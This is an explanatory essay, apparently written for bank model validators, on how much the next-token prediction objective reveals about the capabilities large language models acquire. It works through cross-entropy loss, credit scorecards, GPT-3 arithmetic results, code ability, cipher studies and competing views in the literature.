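# Why next-token prediction objectives say little about the capabilities models acquire

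## The training objective and the question it puts to a validator

Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Llama are neural networks that take a stretch of text and return a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers set the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network, mostly through pretraining, in which the model predicts the tokens in an enormous body of text and a training program scores each prediction against the token that actually followed. The scoring rule, called the next-token objective, is a one-line formula with no term for arithmetic, programming, planning or persuasion, though models pretrained this way have gone on to do all four.

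That gap matters to anyone who must approve such a model for use. Banks have long employed validators, who work independently of a model's builders and judge whether it is sound and fit for its intended purpose. A validator normally starts by asking what the builders designed the model to do. For a language model, the most literal answer is its training objective, which is to predict the next token.

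### The loss, worked through

The number that training tries to make small is the loss, also called cross-entropy. In the notation of Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, it is an average of negative logarithms. Lightly rewritten:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. So $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters, gave to the token that actually came next. The sum runs over all $N$ predictions, and the logarithm is natural. Since the logarithm of a probability below one is negative, the minus sign makes each term positive.

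The sentence "The bank approved the loan" has five tokens if, for simplicity, we count each word as one. The first word serves only as context, which leaves four predictions. The probabilities are invented.

| Text so far | Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | bank | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| The bank | approved | 0.04 | 3.219 |
| The bank approved | the | 0.5 | 0.693 |
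| The bank approved the | loan | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The token losses add up to 9.210, and dividing by four gives an average loss of 2.303. The change in a token's loss depends only on the ratio of its new probability to its old one, so raising "bank" from 0.01 to 0.02 would lower the total by 0.693, exactly as much as raising "loan" from 0.5 to 1. The loss also doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is distributed. The loss for "bank" is 4.605 whether the other 0.99 at the first position went to sensible candidates such as "court" and "company" or to gibberish.

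Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, which is $e^{L}$. In the example, the perplexity is 10, so the model is, on average, choosing among the equivalent of 10 equally likely options. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of one. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends on how many tokens a text contains, so the perplexities of two models that split text into tokens differently are not directly comparable.

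### From a score to a working system

During training, backpropagation calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats over many batches of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the token that actually comes next. As the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains, a chunk of five tokens yields four scored predictions in a single pass, each made from the true preceding text whatever the model predicted earlier. The network's designers don't specify what it should compute to reach a good probability. The updates favour keeping track of a sentence's subject, because that helps to predict verb endings, but they also favour memorising a passage that recurs often enough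 in the data.

Pretraining on a large amount of text produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it pretrained its two models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. A base model can do many tasks by continuing text if the user phrases them suitably. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that asks who wrote "The Origin of Species" and ends with "A:", the usual mark of an answer. A good predictor should find "Charles" likely to come next, and then "Darwin". In this sense, a capability is a kind of task that a model can do when suitably prompted, whether or not anyone intended it. Base models are unreliable, though. Raschka notes that a question laid out like a familiar quiz may get its answer, while a less familiar request with several formatting constraints gets inconsistent results.

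Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining, usually to make it an assistant that follows requests. Instruction tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss but applies it to example requests paired with good responses, often counting only the response tokens. Other methods change the objective. In preference training, people or other models mark one of two answers as better, and the updates make answers like it more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, and a reward, for instance for correctly solving a mathematics problem, determines the direction of the parameter updates. DeepSeek first used example answers and reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other domains, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Next-token prediction on raw text is therefore one of several kinds of training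 that shape the system a customer uses.

### Why a reviewer would turn to the objective

The habit of starting from the objective comes from models where it works well, of which the credit scorecard is the standard example. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter for examiners at the American deposit insurer (its text dates from 2007), describes how a scorecard is usually built. The modeller collects past accounts, normally at least 1,000 good and 1,000 bad, plus about 750 rejected applicants whose likely performance has to be inferred. For ordinary borrowers, "bad" usually means something like 90 days of delinquency or a debt the bank has written off. The modeller then uses statistical analysis to select a small group of characteristics that separate good accounts from bad, such as current indebtedness or time at the present address. The scorecard assigns points to each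 answer and adds them up to give a score.

A reviewer can learn a lot from this before seeing a single result. The target variable, good or bad, states what the model is for. The functional form states how it gets from an applicant to an answer. The Open Risk Manual's *Logistic Regression Credit Scorecard*, an entry in an online reference on risk models, writes the form out as

$$p = \frac{e^{\beta^{T}x}}{1+e^{\beta^{T}x}}$$

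where $x$ lists the applicant's characteristics, $\beta$ holds one weight for each (with a constant), and $p$ is the probability of default. In words: multiply each characteristic by its weight, add up the products, and squeeze the total into the range between zero and one. The same entry is frank about the weak points. The fitting method treats defaults as independent of one another, which they are not, and the logistic form has no economic interpretation. But a reviewer can put a finger on those assumptions and argue about them. Reviewers call this assessing conceptual soundness, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) ties to a model's design, assumptions and data selection, while leaving generative AI outside its scope.

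The scorecard and the language model use the same loss, cross-entropy. Fitting a scorecard by maximum likelihood, the method in the Open Risk Manual, means minimising cross-entropy over two possible outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary. A borrower who defaults after the scorecard put the chance at 0.01 adds 4.605 to the total, just as "bank" did. The scorecard is so legible because its target means one thing and it has few enough weights for a person to read. The loss formula cannot be the reason, since the language model shares it.

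A language model's target is whatever token comes next, in text on any subject that people have written about. Its form is a general-purpose network. The larger DeepSeek model has 1.6 trillion parameters, none of which has a predefined meaning like that of the weight on "time at present address" in a credit-scoring model. A reviewer who wants a short statement of what the builders were aiming at is left with the training objective, which is the nearest thing such a model has to a written theory.

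Testing is also simpler for the scorecard. Someone who had no part in its design scores accounts that weren't used to fit it and checks whether the bad ones rank among the riskiest. The quantity the modeller fitted, the one the validator tests and the one the bank cares about are nearly the same. For a language model, the analogous test measures how well it predicts held-out text, but almost every bank wants the model for something else, such as summarizing complaints or helping with code.

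### Formula, data, reached loss and behaviour

People arguing about what follows from "next-token prediction" often confuse four things: the formula, the training text, the loss a particular model reached, and the behaviour of the finished system that people use.

The next-token prediction objective is much older than the abilities in dispute. *The Objective Wars*, from the newsletter mlfrontiers, traces it to Claude Shannon's 1951 experiments, in which people guessed the next letter of a passage, and to a neural network that Yoshua Bengio trained on next-word prediction in 2003. Bengio's network used about five words of context and, after three weeks on 40 processors, improved perplexity by 10 to 20 per cent over the best older methods. OpenAI's GPT models later used the same objective at a larger scale, so a reviewer who knew only the objective could not tell the 2003 network from GPT-3.

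The training formula sometimes differs slightly from the textbook one. DeepSeek's models add multi-token prediction, which adds weighted cross-entropy terms to the loss for tokens further ahead, and *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) names MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next as other model families that do the same. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their pretraining recipes, as mlfrontiers points out, so an outside validator of their models may have to take even the training objective on trust.

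Developers make many of their deliberate choices about a model's abilities when they choose its training data. The Allen Institute for AI has documented these choices in unusual detail, because it releases the training text and intermediate versions of its models along with the finished ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a stage of 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then a shorter stage on long documents. The developers included instructions and written-out reasoning in the middle stage to prepare the model for post-training. None of these aims appears in the next-token formula, so a validator who read the formula but skipped the data documentation would miss them.

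The loss a model reaches is measured on held-out data after training, and it depends on the size of the model and the length of training as well as on the text. Because it is an average, two models can have the same loss but be good at predicting different tokens. A second model that gave each of the four tokens in "The bank approved the loan" a probability of 0.1 would have the same loss as the first, 2.303, although it is far better at guessing "bank" and far worse at guessing "loan". Over trillions of tokens, such differences could be differences between subjects or skills. A low loss is also not evidence of how the model made its predictions. Raschka makes this point about correct answers, which can come from a general pattern, a memorised passage, or a mixture that nobody can cleanly separate.

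Models can behave differently even when they share the same pretraining formula, pretraining text and pretraining loss. Ettinger and colleagues made several finished models from a single base model: one that writes out its reasoning before answering, one for short direct replies, and some that went straight to reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 stages and variants from the smaller Olmo 3 line. It also runs the reasoning versions with their reasoning switched off by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply, which changes no parameters. A validator therefore needs to judge the system as configured for its use, including details such as whether reasoning is switched on.

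Researchers have given three main answers to the question of what a validator can infer from each of these four kinds of evidence about what a system can do and how it will fail. The first is that the objective reveals almost nothing about capabilities, because too many different abilities can help predict text. The second is that characteristic strengths and weaknesses follow from the objective, so a validator can predict where a model will do well and where it will go wrong by considering what the training rewarded. The third relies on the measured loss rather than the formula. Loss follows regular trends, known as scaling laws, as models and data grow, and researchers who hold this view treat it as the best available forecast of capability.

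## The view that the objective is nearly silent about capabilities

The next-token objective slightly narrows the range of capabilities a model might acquire. Training strengthens whatever internal computation raises the probability of the right token, so a well-trained model should at least write fluent text of the kinds in its training data. People who hold this view accept that much. But they claim that the same formula is compatible with a huge range of models, from one that can only finish stock phrases to one that writes software, and that nobody can tell from the formula which a developer will get. They give three reasons. The formula has barely changed while models' abilities have changed enormously. The loss scores a network's outputs but doesn't determine how the network computes them. The content of what a model learns comes from the training text, which isn't part of the formula.

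### The same formula with different abilities

GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), kept the objective and nearly all of the architecture of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, but used a larger model, more data and a larger training run. In 2026 DeepSeek still pretrains its base models on essentially the same objective, though on about a hundred times as much text as GPT-3. Over the same years, language models went from writing shaky paragraphs to writing working software. The objective hardly changed, so it cannot explain an improvement that large.

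A comparison of models from different years mixes in many other changes, such as cleaner data and reinforcement learning after pretraining. Brown and colleagues also made a more controlled comparison. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same mix of text for 300 billion tokens each. They then tested all eight by in-context learning, where the prompt contains an instruction or some worked examples and the model's parameters stay fixed. A test is zero-shot if the prompt has no examples, one-shot if it has one, and few-shot if it has several, here usually between 10 and 100.

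One of the tasks was to remove stray characters from a word, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". The largest model succeeded 8.26 per cent of the time with no examples in the prompt, 45.4 per cent with one and 67.2 per cent with a hundred. Brown and colleagues thought such an artificial task was unlikely to occur in the training text, though they couldn't rule it out, and took the improvement as a sign that the model learned the task from the prompt. But the same model, also given a hundred examples, restored words spelled backwards only 0.44 per cent of the time. Someone who knew only the formula would have no reason to expect the model to succeed at the first task and fail at the second.

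For arithmetic, the researchers wrote ten sets of 2,000 random problems in plain English ("What is 48 plus 76?") and accepted only exact answers. These are the percentages for adding two numbers below 100:

| Parameters | No examples | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.70 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 350 million | 0.65 | 0.55 | 4.10 |
| 760 million | 0.70 | 3.15 | 3.50 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.85 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
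| 2.7 billion | 1.10 | 12.1 | 8.90 |
| 6.7 billion | 2.54 | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

The models in every row share the same formula and the same training text. Even within a row, accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 15 per cent without examples and 73 per cent with one. With 50 examples, the largest model's accuracy fell from 80.2 per cent on three-digit additions to 25.5 per cent on four-digit ones and 9 to 10 per cent on five-digit problems. There is a separate dispute about whether the rise between the last two rows counts as a sudden jump.

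*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes a similar progression in the GPT-3 family. When asked who the first and second presidents of the United States were, the smallest models put no significant probability on the right names. Larger models put most of the probability on George Washington for both questions, and only even larger ones got both right.

However, the argument from the constant formula applies only to differences between these models. A formula they all share can't explain those differences, but it might well explain what the models have in common, including any failings. Similarly, the oxygen in the air doesn't explain why one house burned and its neighbour did not, but neither would burn without it.

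### What the loss leaves open inside the network

A model might give "124" a high probability after "48 plus 76" because its parameters in effect store that sum, or because they perform something like addition with carrying. The loss is the same in both cases, and the difference appears only on sums that the training text didn't contain. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100 and a million below 1,000, so a stored table has to grow a hundredfold with each extra digit, while the carrying procedure stays the same.

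In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that passes for an intelligent adult by looking up answers its programmers prepared in advance. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) propose treating "this model is a Blockhead" as the default hypothesis and looking for evidence against it. They think language models are more than Blockheads, but stress that the models do reproduce long stretches of their training data.

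Brown and colleagues ran a rough version of that test. They searched GPT-3's training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. For subtraction they found 2. The search would have missed sums set out in columns or tables, but memorised answers could account for GPT-3's addition score of 80.2 per cent only if the training text contained nearly a hundred times as many of the problems as the search found. They also noticed that wrong answers were often missing a carry, which is the kind of mistake a calculation produces.

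Still, the scores don't fit one uniform procedure either. If GPT-3 had used the same method at every length, with a fixed and independent chance of error at each digit, its 80.2 per cent on three-digit problems would imply about 75 per cent on four-digit ones, but it scored 25.5 per cent. Tokenization may be part of the cause. Millière and Buckner point out that GPT-3 represents "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41".

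Later researchers looked inside models and reached different answers about how they do arithmetic. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) studied how Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, adds two numbers of up to nine digits each. The researchers chose arithmetic because they expected a model that did it well to have learned a general rule, but they report that this one had not. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) examined four base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that scored between 98.5 and 100 per cent on simple addition and subtraction. It found separate internal pathways for different digit positions, even in models that read a number like 147 as a single token. The two studies used different models and problems, so their findings do not necessarily conflict. But pretraining had scored all of these models only on their predictions, and no one could have learned either finding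 from the loss.

This matters to a validator because the internal method determines how a model performs outside the tested range. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several commercial models on long additions, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which have since had successors. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew longer, and most of the models made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The one exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could write and run code. Mistakes in carrying and in lining up the digits made up at least 55.6 per cent of every model's errors, and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A perfect score on two-digit sums would have been poor evidence of accuracy on 20-digit ones.

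### The redescription fallacy

Some critics draw a much stronger conclusion from the training task, arguing that a language model cannot really reason, understand or plan because it only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy: inferring that a system lacks some capacity because one can describe its operations in simpler, less flattering terms. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a set of hammers striking strings, and brains can think even though their activity consists of neurons firing.

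The inference is missing a premise, that nothing fitting the simple description could have the capacity in question. Sometimes that premise is true. Bengio's 2003 network had only about five words of context, so we can tell without testing it that it could not have matched a pronoun to a name twenty words back. "It predicts the next token" implies no such limit, because the next token can depend on anything that came before it. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as an exponent of the deflationary view. Yet Shanahan himself says that "a great many tasks that demand intelligence in humans" reduce to next-token prediction if the predictor is good enough. Grzankowski accepts that engineers build and train the models on this objective, and objects only to calling them "just" next-token predictors.

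A bank would commit the fallacy if it wrote in a validation report that a chatbot cannot give investment advice because it merely predicts text. Rejecting this reasoning leaves open whether the chatbot can give good advice. Millière and Buckner hold that a model's architecture, objective, size and training data are often insufficient to settle such questions, and that researchers need evidence about the trained model's behaviour and inner workings.

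### Where the ability to write code came from

Programming best illustrates the argument that content comes from the data. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on text from five sources. These were a filtered crawl of the web, which made up 60 per cent of the mix, a second collection of web pages, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. None is a collection of code. Yet *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI's early investigation of GPT-3 found it could write simple Python programs from a docstring, a short description of what a piece of code should do. Nobody had explicitly trained it for this. Presumably it had picked up the ability from code on ordinary web pages.

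The ability was rudimentary. To measure it, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, called the set HumanEval, and counted a problem as solved only if the model's program passed all the tests for it. GPT-3 solved none. So a model that could write simple programs scored zero on a reasonable test of programming, and a validator relying on that test would have concluded that the model couldn't program.

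OpenAI's researchers then trained GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-sharing site GitHub. The 12-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. To the researchers' surprise, starting from a model already trained on ordinary text made training faster but did not improve the final result, so most of Codex's ability came from the code.

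A comparison of models from different groups supports that reading. The research group EleutherAI trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public dataset that was 8 per cent GitHub code. GPT-J solved 11.4 per cent of the problems in HumanEval. OpenAI's GPT models of similar size, trained with the same objective but without such a collection of code, solved almost none. The models also differed in other details, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but their shared objective can't be the cause of the gap.

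By 2026, problems the size of HumanEval's no longer test the strongest models, which write, run and repair code across whole software projects. They now also write code to do other tasks, as with the Gemini model that avoided the usual errors in long addition by running a program. Reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining account for part of that progress, but researchers first found the ability to write code in a finished model that they had trained for general prediction.

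### Abilities that nobody thought to list

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic based a policy argument on observations like these in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They described a paradox in which developers can predict a model's overall loss quite precisely before training it, but not its specific capabilities. Any single task is a very small part of everything the model predicts, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly, much as daily weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

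They also argued that, even without abrupt changes in ability, whole areas of ability may stay unknown until somebody happens to ask, because users can type anything into a language model. To illustrate this, they had a language model predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, though they believe no one should use a language model for this task. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, which include scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. Each prompt contained a short description of a defendant and a few solved examples.

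Accuracy rose with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS. Its mistakes were also skewed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants 1.92 times as often as white ones. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left out the defendant's race and 2.21 when the prompt included it. Neither the model nor COMPAS is a good predictor, and the language model had examples to work from, so this is hardly evidence of a hidden ability. But it should worry a reviewer that people can use a general text predictor as a scoring model, with the same problems of discrimination, though no one designed it for that. A bank's staff, for example, could use one to score loan applicants.

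Ganguli and colleagues expected companies to keep building and deploying such models anyway, since predictable returns to scale make the investment look safe. They recommended five things:

- public computing resources, so that academics and governments can study large models as well as companies can;
- more red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour before release;
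- experiments with regulation and outside oversight, including independent auditing;
- better evaluation tools, including ones that search for unknown capabilities instead of measuring known ones;
- research into when and why abilities jump.

All five aim at studying or governing models that developers have built, and none involves examining the training objective more closely.

Researchers who knew the objective well have said that the models' abilities surprised them. Ethan Dyer, a Google researcher who helped organise a test of 204 varied tasks, told Quanta Magazine that the models surprised him even though he was trying to expect surprises. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford said he knew of no earlier literature that discussed language models having such abilities. Their surprise is weaker evidence for this view than it sounds. Experts may have failed to foresee these abilities because the objective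 gave them nothing to go on, or because few of them had seriously tried to work out what good prediction would require.

### The analogy with natural selection

Defenders of this view often compare pretraining with evolution. Natural selection favours heritable traits that lead organisms to leave more descendants. That criterion has applied to every living thing, and it doesn't specify eyes, wings or language. Someone who knew only the criterion could hardly have predicted bats, let alone that humans would eventually do algebra, which can't have helped their ancestors survive. In this comparison, low prediction loss is like reproductive success, a simple standard that very different internal machinery can satisfy.

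The comparison between pretraining and evolution is fair within limits, and it counters the belief that a simple criterion can only produce simple things. But biologists derive specific predictions from natural selection, which explains, for instance, why most sexually reproducing species produce roughly equal numbers of males and females. If pretraining resembles evolution, we should expect its objective to explain some things about the resulting models too.

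Selection also acts on random variation, while gradient descent makes changes calculated to reduce the loss. This makes training far more efficient, though it doesn't by itself make the outcome easier to foresee. The more damaging difference is that our ancestors' environment contained no algebra textbooks, so selection could never have rewarded them for completing an equation. GPT-3's training text did contain sums and snippets of code, and every correct prediction inside one of them lowered the loss directly. Algebra in apes is surprising because nothing in their evolutionary past looked like it, and that reason doesn't apply to Python in a model trained on the web.

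### Could a reviewer of the data have foreseen it?

The best objection to this view is that a validator could also have examined the training data. Even if the formula doesn't indicate which capabilities a model will acquire, a validator who read the data would have found code and arithmetic in it, and might have predicted a model that could do both.

Training data clearly does help predict some capabilities. Knowing that 8 per cent of the Pile was code from GitHub, one could have guessed that GPT-J would program better than a model of its size trained without such a collection. Data can also reveal where a model will be weak. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in the Pile, then tested GPT-J on addition and multiplication. The first number in each problem was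 below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They ranked the problems by how common the first number was. With two worked examples in the prompt, multiplication accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the tenth of problems with the most common first numbers than on the tenth with the rarest. The model was more than 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23.

Common numbers, such as 10, also tend to be easy to work with, and the researchers observed frequencies without varying them, so frequency itself may matter less than it appears to. Even so, this is a success for data review, because a validator with the counts could have predicted which sums GPT-J was most likely to get wrong.

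In the same experiment, GPT-J's average accuracy was 88.2 per cent for addition, where the gap was 16.8 points, and 35.9 per cent for multiplication, which used the same ranges of numbers. The frequency of "24" in the Pile is the same for both operations, so a reviewer couldn't have used it to predict that the model would be good at one and bad at the other. All eight GPT-3 models learned from the same mix of text, yet one got 2 per cent of two-digit sums right and another got them all. A review of that text might have justified predicting "probably some arithmetic" for both, but it couldn't have shown how accurate each would be.

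A reviewer also cannot safely infer that an ability is absent because its subject is missing from the inventory. The developers of GPT-2 filtered its training text to make it English only, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, and Brown and colleagues report that GPT-2 could translate between French and English to some extent. A reviewer working from the documentation would have recorded no French. Developers can also be wrong about what is in the data. A bug in GPT-3's filtering left in some of the test material they had meant to remove, and by the time they knew, retraining was too expensive.

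Useful training data also need not resemble the ability it produces. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms, containing no natural language, before training them on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The models then did better at language, code generation and common-sense reasoning. Someone sorting the data by topic would have had no obvious reason to connect the abstract sequences with these abilities. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) notes that researchers understand much less about which properties of data produce reasoning than about how models acquire facts. Training data is therefore least useful for predicting reasoning abilities, which are also the hardest to test by other means.

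All of this assumes that the reviewer can see the data. An outside validator usually can't see the data for the models that banks are most likely to buy, because the developers keep their pretraining recipes private. Where the data are open, they are probably most useful for choosing what to test. A reviewer could test subjects the text covers heavily, where unplanned abilities are likely, and cases it rarely contains, such as the less common numbers on which GPT-J did badly.

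## The view that strengths and weaknesses can be read off the objective

Even if the training objective doesn't specify any abilities, someone who knows what training rewarded, and on what text, might be able to predict where a model will do well and where it will fail. GPT-J's trouble with uncommon numbers gives some reason for optimism about this. People who ask what habits an imperfect next-token predictor would pick up have had more success than those who ask what a perfect one would have to know.

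### What a perfect predictor would have to know

The closing balance on a bank statement follows from the transactions above it. A model that reliably gives the right figure a high probability on statements it has never seen must be doing something like addition. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes this point about text in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, reports in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that Sutskever holds that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes in the world that produced it.

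Yudkowsky adds that predicting text can take more skill than writing it did. The web probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote it could pick 43 and 47 and multiply them to get 2,021, but a model that has read only "2,021" must factor it to predict the 43. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT to manage this for very large primes. A scientist can also write down the result of an experiment that nobody was clever enough to predict. The objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached human level.

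The mathematics bears this out for the ideal case. Suppose that token $v$ follows a certain stretch of text with true probability $p(v)$, and that a model gives it probability $q(v)$. The average loss at that point is

$$-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v) + \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The first term on the right depends only on the text. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. A perfect predictor therefore assigns each continuation its true probability, but it still can't predict the outcomes of chance events. Its average loss on reports of a fair coin toss is 0.693. The pseudonymous writer janus, quoted in a reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, calls this ideal "Bayes-optimal conditional inference".

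Other readers objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the training task is harder than being a human. They thought it compared near-perfect performance at predicting text with ordinary performance at being human, since people are also far from perfect at most things they do. But they accepted the narrower claim that the objective keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level.

That claim describes a limiting case, and actual models are some way from it. One test uses cloze probabilities, the shares of people who complete a sentence with each possible word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared them with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of small, older research models. The match could be impressive, but models of every size had major deficiencies in the probabilities they gave to people's answers. This evidence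 is imperfect, because even an ideal predictor of web text might not match what volunteers write. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) reports a more general difficulty with learning the full distribution of possible next tokens, and finds signs of it in models trained on real text.

A loss close to the limit doesn't guarantee correct output either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that when a common type of network has to copy a string of zeros and ones, its loss can be arbitrarily close to zero even though the copy is wrong. For example, suppose a model copying 1,000 digits gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9999 every time except once, when it gives it 0.4. Its loss averaged over the string is about 0.001, but if it always outputs the likelier digit, it will get that one digit wrong.

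The argument also doesn't establish which abilities come first. Suppose that one token in a billion is a prime factor in a list like Yudkowsky's, and that learning to factor would raise the probability of each from one in a million to one. The average loss would fall by about 0.000000014. If the word "the" makes up 5 per cent of tokens, raising its probability by a hundredth of its current value would lower the loss by about 0.0005, some 36,000 times as much. Training should therefore usually favour small gains on common tokens over rare skills, however impressive. But the order also depends on how hard each improvement is for the network to learn, which isn't part of the formula.

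### What "it only predicts words" leaves open

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion in the paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". They argued that a language model strings together linguistic forms according to how they combined in its training text, without reference to meaning, so its fluency is no reason to think that it understands anything.

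Their argument depends on the premise that a system trained only on the form of language cannot acquire meaning. The popular version tends to drop that premise and infer directly from the training task that models only memorise, or only learn shallow patterns. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that these descriptions are often true of language models but denies that they always are. Its evidence includes small networks of the same general type that learned fully general procedures for addition. Those networks weren't language models, so they show that such training can produce a general rule, but not that GPT-4 or any other language model has learned one.

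Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that a person predicts the next sensation at the same level of description at which an AI predicts the next token. It adds that an AI may also do something more at the levels where a person does. Like other replies to the redescription fallacy, this comparison doesn't settle whether a particular model thinks.

The objective is compatible with both the deflationary reading, which assumes that a predictor learns only the minimum needed to predict text, and the perfect-predictor argument, which assumes that it learns everything that could help. The deflationary reading does contain a testable idea, that a model's performance depends on how common a sequence of words was in its training text.

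### Starting from the problem that training poses

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies that idea and is probably the best example of a successful prediction from the objective. (Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it.) The paper borrows its method from the study of animals and people. Clark's nutcracker, for example, is a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, so one would expect it to have a good memory for places. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried seeds.

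For a language model, the corresponding problem is to predict the next word of internet text with the computations available to a neural network. The researchers left out post-training, on the grounds that pretraining was much the longer stage. They made three predictions about accuracy:

- It should be higher on tasks that are common in the training text than on rare ones of equal complexity.
- It should be higher when the correct output is a likely piece of text.
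- It should sometimes be higher when the input is a likely piece of text, though this effect should be weaker.

They expected these effects even in tasks with a single correct answer, where probability should logically make no difference. They claimed only that a model would do the harder version less well, not that it couldn't do it.

### The shift cipher by hand

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. To decode a message, one counts back the same number of places. "Jryy" with a shift of 13 and "Iqxx" with a shift of 12 both stand for the same word:

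| Letter with shift 13 | Count back 13 | Letter with shift 12 | Count back 12 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J (10th) | 10 − 13 + 26 = 23 | I (9th) | 9 − 12 + 26 = 23 | W |
| r (18th) | 18 − 13 = 5 | q (17th) | 17 − 12 = 5 | e |
| y (25th) | 25 − 13 = 12 | x (24th) | 24 − 12 = 12 | l |
| y (25th) | 25 − 13 = 12 | x (24th) | 24 − 12 = 12 | l |

A person who can decode a message whose letters have been shifted 13 places in the alphabet can also decode one with a shift of 12. But a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet, where forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a sentence encoded with a shift of 13 that began with "Jryy", and it correctly returned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When they encoded the same sentence with a shift of 12, it returned "Wait, we are not prepared for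 the apocalypse yet."

To explain why they expected such errors, the researchers used Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

Here the input is the coded message and the output is a possible answer. If the model knows the cipher perfectly, $P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})$ is zero for every answer but the right one, so it doesn't matter how likely each answer is as English. If the model is a little unsure of the cipher, this probability is above zero for several answers, and those that are likelier as English have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if it performed this calculation, not that it actually does so.

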